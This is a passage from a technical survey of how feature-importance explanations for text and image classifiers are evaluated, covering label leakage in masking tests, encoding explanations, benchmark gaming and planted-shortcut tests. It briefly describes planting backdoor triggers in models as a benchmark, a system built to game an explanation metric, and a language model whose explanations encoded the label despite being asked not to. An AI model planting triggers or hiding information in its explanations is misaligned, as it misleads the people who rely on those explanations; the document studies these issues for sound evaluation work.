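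- The mitigator, I(C; M | x′), is what the positions would add for someone who has already seen the masked input.

Suppose an explanation hides the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and that the other words don't help predict the label. The feature information is zero and the mask information is one bit. If the tester uses visible mask tokens, anyone who sees the masked review also sees the positions, so the mitigator is zero. The total is one bit, and a retrained model can classify every review correctly. If the tester could fill the gaps with words that looked completely natural, the mitigator would be one bit and the total would be zero.

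Mutual information gives only a range for how accurate the best predictions can be. With two equally common labels, half a bit means the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

Rong and colleagues measured how much masks reveal about the class on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They produced masks with eight importance measures, all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, another gradient method. Then they trained an image classifier on the black-and-white masks alone. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full pictures.

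They also trained a small network to tell which pixels had been replaced. When the replacement was a fixed colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero. A retrained model in ROAR tests on these pictures could therefore get most of its accuracy from the pattern of replaced pixels.

In Rong and colleagues' formal setup, the mask depends only on the model and the picture, not on the correct label. The mask can still reveal the label because it can reflect the model's prediction, which is usually right, and because the outline of the hidden area may resemble the object.

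### Making the mask harder to see

Their remedy, Noisy Linear Imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a model can't detect the averages.

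To see whether this helped, Rong and colleagues ranked the eight measures with two tests. The usual test removes the most important pixels first. The reverse test removes the least important first, so accuracy should stay high if the measure is good. The table gives the rank correlations. Food-101 is a larger dataset of food photographs.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, averages | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, averages |
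|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With the averages, retraining made little difference to the rankings on either dataset. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting method Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one measure on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

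The evidence that the two removal orders agree is weaker. On Food-101 without retraining, the setting ROAD uses, the correlation fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease, and note that the measures' curves there were often so close that small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a measure could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

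### What carries over to text

The equation applies to any kind of input, but the 80% figure applies only to those pictures. A text mask is a list of positions, so it can't trace the outline of an object, but it could still carry a label in principle. There are 190 ways to hide two tokens out of 20, and three of them are enough to encode three labels. To measure this leak, a tester could replace all the visible words with one placeholder, keep the mask tokens, and train a classifier on the result.

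This control would miss the leak in the "and" example. If the hidden positions follow the same pattern in positive and negative reviews, the mask information is zero and the classifier will do no better than chance. The leak comes from the "and"s that stay visible, which the equation counts as feature information. So when a tester explains the correct label, even the feature information can be contaminated.

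The remedy is also harder to apply to text. Averaging works for images because neighbouring pixels are similar (their correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.89), but there is no useful average of two words. A language model could fill the gaps with natural-looking words, but in "The movie is ■. I really liked it" it would probably produce "great" or something similar, which restores the information the tester wanted to remove. Rong and colleagues had a related problem when they used a neural network to generate the missing pixels. The mask was harder to detect, but the network sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body.

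### Whether leakage can make an explanation look better

Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more. This is mostly right for a single measure under ROAR or Recursive ROAR, because leaked information should help the retrained model, which raises the measure's curve and lowers its score. A possible exception is a leak that is stronger in the training texts than in the test texts, because the retrained model might rely on it too much.

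The argument doesn't extend to comparisons between measures. Suppose that, without leakage, masking by measure A would lower performance by ten points more than random masking, and masking by measure B would lower it by seven more. If leakage restores six points under A and none under B, B will look better, by seven points to four. Something like this may have happened in Rong and colleagues' tests. When the most important pixels were removed first, a smoothed version of integrated gradients came last of the four versions if the pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, but first if they were replaced with the averages.

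It also doesn't cover tests without retraining. The original model in the "and" example still treats "and" as a sign of a positive review. When the tester masks the word only in positive reviews, the model calls all 1,000 of them negative. It also gets the 400 negative reviews with "and" wrong, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The measure therefore looks better than any explanation could if masking only removed information. RACU scores above 100% can arise in the same way.

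In the reverse test, where high accuracy counts as success, a label leak directly raises an explanation's score. Rong and colleagues describe a meaningless explanation that hides pixels at the top of the picture for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained model can predict the class from the position of the hidden pixels, so the explanation gets the best possible score. The same would work on text if the explanation masked the beginning of reviews in one class and the end of reviews in the other.

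Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found that ordinary importance measures can also benefit. They used heart recordings, eye scans and hospital discharge summaries. A language model used the summaries to predict whether the patient would return within 30 days. They kept only the highest-ranked parts of each input and measured the probability that a second model gave to the correct label. On all three datasets, for many measures that explained the correct label, this probability was higher with part of the input than with all of it.

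The second model had trained only on random masks, so it couldn't have learned a code from the positions. The likely reason is that the measures left out evidence against the correct label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a summary that says the patient "denies chest pain". The full text might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without "denies" it might appear to be 80%.

Errors in the second model could also produce such results. To estimate how much these errors mattered, Jethani and colleagues used measures that provably can't beat the full input on average. Two of these still appeared to beat it slightly, one of them on the discharge summaries. Their margin was smaller than that of the measures that explained the correct label, so leakage was probably the main cause.

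### Explaining the predicted label

One solution is to explain the label that the model predicts. The mask then depends only on the text and the model, so the masked text can't contain more information about the correct label than the full text did. In the "and" example, the model predicts "positive" for every review with the word, so the tester masks it everywhere:

| Where the tester masks "and" | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
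|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60% | 60% |
| In positive reviews only (explaining the correct label) | 30% | 70% |
| In all reviews (explaining the predicted label) | 50% | 50% |

(The last column assumes that the retrained model can't tell which word a mask token replaced.)

The method works perfectly here because the model uses only one word. When a model is 95% accurate, a mask that depends on its predicted label can reveal almost as much as one that depends on the correct label. A retrained model could then stay close to 95% accuracy by inferring the original model's prediction from the mask. Explaining the predicted label therefore limits leakage, but the limit is high for accurate models.

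The concern about wrong predictions remains for tests that track accuracy. A tester can instead measure how often the prediction changes, or how much the model's confidence in it falls. Comprehensiveness measures the fall in confidence, so the correct label doesn't affect it.

An explanation of the predicted label can still be one-sided. Jethani and colleagues describe a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the model puts the risk of death at 52%, the highlights may omit everything that suggests the patient will survive. They propose measures designed to preserve the probabilities of all the labels, which should keep words like "denies" in the highlights. These measures did best on the heart recordings and eye scans. On the discharge summaries, two measures that explained only the predicted label scored slightly higher (−0.614 compared with −0.618, where closer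 to zero is better), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

### Explanations that encode the label

Some systems train one model to select words and another to predict the label from the selected words. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the input fully determines the label, the first model can encode the label by selecting at most one feature. For example, it could keep the first word of a review for "positive" and the second for "negative", whatever the words are. The second model would then predict every label correctly, even though the selected words would be useless as an explanation.

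The paper's remedy, EVAL-X, scores the selected words with a separate model trained on random masks, which can't have learned the code. Masked fine-tuning, which avoids retraining, has the same advantage in masking tests. But it doesn't correct for the choice of label. A model trained on random masks would still associate "and" with positive reviews, so it would also score 30% in the example above. To avoid both distortions, a tester needs to explain the predicted label and not retrain on the chosen masks.

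Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that EVAL-X can be gamed too. They took a model's predicted label for a film review and selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, without using any information about how the model had reached its prediction. The EVAL-X model was 61.5% accurate with one selected word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100, which is practically the same as the original model's 92.5%. The low accuracy with one word shows that EVAL-X does catch very short codes of this kind.

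Hsia and colleagues also raised comprehensiveness without changing any explanations or any predictions on complete reviews. They trained a detector to recognize reviews with the explanation removed and identify the label the model had originally predicted. When the detector found such a review, their system set its confidence in that label to zero. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random words. Ordinary models aren't designed to do this, but a developer trying to win a benchmark could build one that does.

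*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem more generally. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which words it selected helps to predict the label even after accounting for what those words say. The readmission example fits this definition if the measure leaves out "denies" because of what the word implies, since the choice then depends on a word that the reader can't see.

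Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and EVAL-X don't reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and propose a score, STRIPE-X, that does. They used STRIPE-X to find encoding in a language model's explanations of sentiment in film reviews. The prompt had asked for explanations that didn't encode, according to the final abstract of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

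*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) introduces SUWR, a method that rules out encoding by design. SUWR starts with everything hidden and reveals features in several rounds. It bases each choice only on what it has already revealed and can't take a choice back, so its selection can't contain information about anything still hidden. But SUWR is a new way of selecting features, so it can't test gradients or attention, which use the whole text before ranking any of it.

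### Planting a known answer

Another option is to build a model for which the tester already knows the right explanation. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, do this for images with a benchmark called BackX:

1. Add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures and change their labels to a chosen target class.
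2. Train the model until it predicts the target class whenever the trigger is present.
3. Ask an importance measure to explain that prediction.
4. Replace the pixels it ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean picture.
5. Check whether the model still predicts the target class, and how much of the trigger the measure found.

Yang and colleagues also check whether confidence in the original class recovers. This guards against measures that lower confidence in the target class without finding the trigger.

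They argue that leakage is negligible because the restored pixels come from a clean picture and contain no information about the target class. It is at least as important that they use the same model throughout, so nothing in the test can learn to infer the label from the mask. The restored pictures also look much more natural than pictures with blank areas.

A text version could replace a word in each training example with a rare trigger word and later restore the original word. This would avoid most of the problems with mask tokens, but it would test only whether a measure can find one planted word that decides the prediction. Ordinary predictions often depend on several weaker clues, and a measure that finds the trigger every time may still rank those clues badly.

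## What should an explanation show when a model uses a shortcut?

A faithful explanation should highlight whatever the model used, even when that is a shortcut. If an NLI model predicts "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "not", the explanation should highlight "not". People might find an explanation that highlighted the nouns and verbs more convincing, but it would hide the shortcut.

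A highlighted "not" doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut, though. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "The dogs are not outdoors" is a contradiction, and "not" is a good reason to label it as one. The hypothesis "The dogs are not asleep" follows from the premise. A model that understands negation and a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would both depend on "not" in the first example, but they would give different answers to the second. A developer can use the explanation to decide which word to investigate, but then has to change the text and check how the model responds.

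Text length and the commonest label are harder to explain, because no word carries them.

### Planting a known shortcut

Planting a known answer, as the BackX benchmark does for images, also works for text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented words that didn't occur in their datasets and gave them a meaning through one of three rules:

- Single token: one invented word always goes with label 0, and another always goes with label 1.
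- Token in context: the same two words determine the label only if a further invented word is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both words are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post with the same title, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". Because "zeroa" comes before "onea", the label is negative, although the review is obviously positive.

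The test works like this:

1. Copy random examples from a dataset, insert the invented words at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. Adding these examples makes the dataset 20% larger.
2. For the rules that need two words, also put one of the words into some ordinary examples without changing their labels. This teaches the model that one word isn't enough.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
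4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of those texts with each importance measure, and check whether the invented words come first.

Step 4 establishes what a correct explanation should show. Bastings and colleagues used the film reviews in SST-2 and IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every test set with shortcuts, while those trained on ordinary data scored 50%. The models trained on mixed data must therefore have learned the rule, and the rest of the text did not help predict these labels. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

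A positive review with a planted "positive" word may give the model two reasons for its answer. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

They scored each measure in two ways. Precision is the share of the planted words that appear at the top of the ranking, counting only the top token for a single-token rule and the top two for the others. Rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted words. The table gives precision, averaged over the three datasets:

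| Model | Importance measure | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| BERT | Input times gradient | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| BERT | LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| LSTM | Gradient | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| LSTM | Input times gradient | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 100% | 78% | 86% |
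| LSTM | LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% |

(Input times gradient multiplies a token's gradient by the numbers that represent the token. Integrated gradients uses mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.)

The plain gradient was clearly the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. A single planted word was too easy a test, because LIME found it almost every time in both models but missed about a quarter of the words in the two-word shortcuts.

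The ranks of the shortcut words explain some of the middling scores. With the LSTM on IMDB, the gradient had a precision of about 50% for both two-word rules because it usually ranked one word near the top and the other far down. Finding both words took 22 tokens on average for one rule and about 50 for the other. With BERT and the token-in-context rule on the same dataset, the gradient's average rank was 2, which is perfect, but LIME's was 97 and that of integrated gradients was about 110, too far down for anyone reading a highlighted review to look.

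Small choices in the set-up mattered as much as the choice of measure. The gradient gives each token hundreds of numbers, which the tester has to combine into one score. The results above used their overall size (the L2 norm). Averaging them instead lets positive and negative numbers cancel, and precision for BERT fell to between 34% and 46%. For integrated gradients on SST-2 with the ordered pair, precision was 71% with mask tokens as the baseline, 31% with zeros and 14% with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space.

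Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as input times gradient for BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This may be because BERT first rescales the numbers for each token to a standard size, which could undo the shrinking towards zero that integrated gradients relies on. Zeros would then not work as an empty input.

Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on English tasks with two labels, so small differences in the table mean little. The difference between BERT and the LSTM is much too large for these limitations to matter.

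### Do natural shortcuts behave the same way?

Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid alternative to their own test, but object that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted shortcut than on ordinary ones.

On IMDB, Recursive ROAR results matched the finding of Bastings and colleagues that the gradient is a poor measure for an LSTM. But for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, integrated gradients did better than the gradient, even with zeros as the baseline. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the retraining, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the results suggest that a developer shouldn't choose a measure for ordinary predictions based only on tests with planted shortcuts.

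*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses less extreme shortcuts. It adds actors' names to film reviews and trains GPT-2 on the edited reviews. The names are ordinary words, they don't always go with the same label, and one shortcut appears in only 72 reviews, or about 0.3% of the data. In Bastings and colleagues' mixed data, by contrast, a sixth of the examples contained a rule that never failed.

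The paper compares LIME and integrated gradients with a new measure, head-based token attribution (HTA), which traces the model's intermediate decisions back to tokens. It also applies them to negative reviews with no planted name, where explanations are much harder to judge because there is no known answer. In a review that ends "Rating: 4/10", HTA gives the highest score to "10", which is plausible because ratings are a known shortcut in this dataset. In another, which blames the director for a "terrible flick", the top token is "director", not "terrible". Either GPT-2 has learned something odd about directors or HTA is wrong, and we can't tell which from the highlighted text.

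A natural shortcut can also look weak in a masking test. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a numerical rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, while replacing it with its opposite, such as 9 for 1, changed 34%.

The rating clearly influenced the model, but the model could usually reach the same answer from the rest of the review. Correctly ranking the rating first may therefore add little to a measure's score in a masking test. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 78% of these reviews, compared with 64% for the gradient and 1.7% for random tokens.

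### Can people spot a shortcut from an explanation?

A faithful explanation is of little use for debugging if nobody can identify the shortcut from it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students in machine learning to find planted shortcuts in film reviews. The shortcuts were common adjectives, first names or pronouns associated with one label in the training data. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also type in their own texts and see what the model predicted.

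| What the students saw | Shortcut identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, no highlights | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| The misclassified review, with highlights from integrated gradients | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews, with highlights | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Highlights evidently helped a great deal. It is less certain that highlighting training reviews works better than highlighting the misclassified review, because each row is based on nine attempts. Even in the best condition, experienced people missed more than half of the shortcuts, although these shortcuts depended on single words.

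In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers studied a model that separates real hotel reviews from fake ones, then edited reviews to lower its confidence. For a BERT model, workers who saw popular explanations of individual predictions did no better than workers who saw no explanation. Workers did better with a list of word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. A shortcut is a pattern across many texts, so it makes sense that a summary over many texts reveals it better than a few highlighted examples.

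People also misread highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) gave people sentences with highlighted words and asked how important each word had been to the model. Their answers depended partly on irrelevant factors such as word length, even though the colours already showed the importance. A strong colour may therefore not be enough to show readers how important a short word like "not" was.

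### When no word carries the shortcut

Integrated gradients has a property that makes it possible to work out what happens when a model uses only length. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls it completeness. Let F(x) be the model's output for the text x, and F(x′) its output for the baseline x′. Then:

sum of all token scores = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores divide up the difference between the text and the baseline. Anything the two have in common gets no score.

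Suppose a sentiment model uses only length and gives every ten-token text a 90% probability of being positive. The text is "The movie is great. I really liked it." and the baseline is ten mask tokens. The model outputs 90% for both, so the scores sum to zero.

A sum of zero could still hide large scores that cancel. *Axiomatic Attribution* rules this out with another property, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls "dummy": if an input has no effect on the model's output, its score is zero. Here the words have no effect, so every token scores zero. (In a real network, this holds only if the output also stays the same at the artificial points between a mask token and a word. If it doesn't, some positive and negative scores may remain as noise.)

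When the explanation gives every token a score of zero, the ranking is arbitrary. Masking tokens doesn't change the length, so the predictions stay the same whatever order the tokens are masked in, and the measure's curve matches the random curve. The explanation is perfectly faithful but gets an ACU of zero.

Now suppose that the baseline is an empty text, for which the model's output is 50%. The scores must sum to 40 points. Let g(n) be the output for a text of n tokens, and assume that the model treats a half-present token as half a token. Every token then has the same role, so each gets the same share:

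score of each token = (g(n) − g(0)) / n = (90% − 50%) / 10 = 4 points

The explanation gives "great" and "the" four points each. This is a reasonable description of a model that counts tokens, but a reader who sees ten equally pale highlights is unlikely to conclude that length determined the prediction.

The shares need not be equal. A model could recognise long texts by checking whether there is an eighth token. The eighth token in this review is "liked", so "liked" would get all 40 points. The highlight would look like a good explanation of a positive review, although any other word in that position would have got the same score. If the tester replaced "liked" with a mask token, the position would still be occupied and the prediction would stay the same. The masking test would count against the measure, even though the score was correct for an empty baseline.

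Both baselines are legitimate. The masked baseline helps explain why the model prefers this text to others of the same length, while the empty baseline helps explain why it prefers this text to no text at all. A tester who masks tokens should use the masked baseline, because the masking test also compares texts of the same length. The zeros that *Axiomatic Attribution* recommends for text are usually closer to the masked baseline, because they replace the words without removing their positions.

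Other measures have the same limits. Leave-one-out gives every token a score of zero if it replaces tokens with a mask token. If it deletes them instead, every word gets the same score, g(n) − g(n − 1). The gradient is also zero for a model that ignores the words. LIME may return small random scores instead of zeros because it estimates them from a sample.

Highlights can also hide a model's preference for the most common label, because that preference is already in the baseline output. *Axiomatic Attribution* advises choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for the whole prediction. With two classes this can't work for both, because their probabilities on any baseline add up to 100%. The earlier sentiment model gives "negative" 80% on masked text, so if it is 95% confident that a review is negative, the word scores add up to only 15 points. The other 80 come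 from the model's default and don't appear in the highlights. Many tools also rescale the colours so that the top word is always dark, which makes 15 points look the same as 75. Printing the baseline output next to the highlighted text would solve both problems.

Some newer methods do score position. One is the version of layer-wise relevance propagation in *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025). Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the model's output among the parts of each layer, working back to the input. Language models like BERT represent a token's position separately from its meaning, and earlier versions of the method for such models scored only the meaning. Bakish and colleagues point out that this loses part of the total. They also construct a small task that depends only on position, and argue that the earlier versions give unfaithful explanations for it.

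Bakish and colleagues' own method scores a token's meaning and its position, then adds the positive parts into one number. It did better than earlier versions in tests on text and images. But the sum is unhelpful for detecting a length shortcut, because "liked" would again get a high score with no sign of whether its meaning or its position was responsible. Reporting the position scores separately, as they do in one comparison, would be more informative. They didn't test it on a length shortcut.

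### Telling a bad explanation from an empty one

If a measure's curve matches the random curve, either the measure ranked the words badly or the model did not need them. The random curve is the quickest way to tell which. If performance falls as random words are masked, the model was using words and the measure failed to find them. If the curve stays flat all the way to the fully masked score, the model did not need the words.

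A flat curve shows that the model does not need the words, but it may still use them when they are present, as BERT did with the film ratings. Two further controls change the text without hiding anything. One replaces the words with those of another text of the same length. The other keeps the words and changes the length, for example by adding neutral sentences.

| What the model uses | Random masking | Different words, same length | Same words, different length |
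|---|---|---|---|
| Words, which the measure ranks badly | Performance falls | Predictions often change | Predictions mostly stay the same |
| Length | Performance stays flat | Predictions stay the same | Predictions often change |
| Only its default label | Performance stays flat | Predictions stay the same | Predictions stay the same |
| Words, with length as a substitute | Performance stays nearly flat | Predictions often change | Results vary |

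The tester should run these controls on the original model, since a retrained one may have switched to using length.

Completeness also provides a check for individual texts, which doesn't require an explanation. The tester runs the model on the text and on a masked version of it, and the difference between the two outputs is the total that the words' scores must add up to. If the difference is 60 points and the ranking does no better than random, the measure has failed. If the difference is one point, a flat explanation may be right, but strong words may also be cancelling each other out, as "great" and "slow" might in a mixed review, and replacing the words would reveal this.

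The most direct control is to plant a word shortcut in the same dataset, as Bastings and colleagues did, and leave the length cue in place. Flat scores on ordinary texts are more believable if the measure detects the planted word, and mean very little if it doesn't.

### Explanations that cover only the premise

In NLI, the shortcut is often a word in the hypothesis, such as "sleeping" or "not". Madsen and colleagues score and mask only the premise, so their explanations can't include these hypothesis words, whichever measure they use.

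Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the model is 95% confident that it contradicts the premise. The model's confidence is still 85% with the premise masked, and falls to 33% with both texts masked. If the baseline masks only the premise, the explanation divides just the ten points between 85% and 95% among the premise words. The 52 points that come from the hypothesis are part of the baseline, like the default label above. If the tester rescales the ten points for display, some word in the premise will look decisive.

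The premise scores may correctly describe what the premise adds once the hypothesis is known, and a masking test on the premise can check that. They are misleading only as an explanation of the whole prediction. For example, if Bastings and colleagues' invented words were planted in the hypothesis as a shortcut and the tester scored only the premise, every measure would have a precision of 0%.

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to rank the tokens in both texts of each pair for a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. They masked the tokens one at a time, starting with the least important, until the prediction changed. The words left just before the change are the trigger. They then searched ANLI, a dataset designed to fool NLI models, for other pairs with the same trigger.

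Most of the triggers that Haraguchi and colleagues classed as shortcuts were in the hypothesis. The model predicted "contradiction" for 80.3% of the ANLI pairs whose hypothesis contained "never" and 55.0% of those with "not". On the pairs with "not", its F1 was 55.6 points below its overall score. The method also found a cue that they describe as previously unknown, "soon" for neutral. An explanation that highlights "not" needs this kind of follow-up, because the method tests the word in texts where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

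Some triggers are less reliable than others. If the prediction never changes during masking, the method returns the last word left. This is likely to happen when the model predicts its default class, and Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that such a trigger may not be genuine. The check on ANLI should remove many of these, but a model that often predicts "neutral" anyway would also do so for many pairs containing "soon", so that word could still pass the check.

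Scoring both texts still doesn't reveal shortcuts that depend on how the texts relate. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the premise "The banker is in a tall building" and the hypothesis "the banker is tall". A model may call this an entailment because every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. An explanation could correctly highlight all of those words without showing a reader that the model relied on the overlap.

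Pezeshkpour and colleagues address this by highlighting words in the training pairs that most influenced the prediction. Those hypotheses also contain words that aren't in the premise, so highlights that fall on the shared words are informative. With the best version of the method, the top word was in both texts in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. However, the researchers already knew to look for overlap, and someone who didn't would have to notice the pattern from the highlighted pairs.
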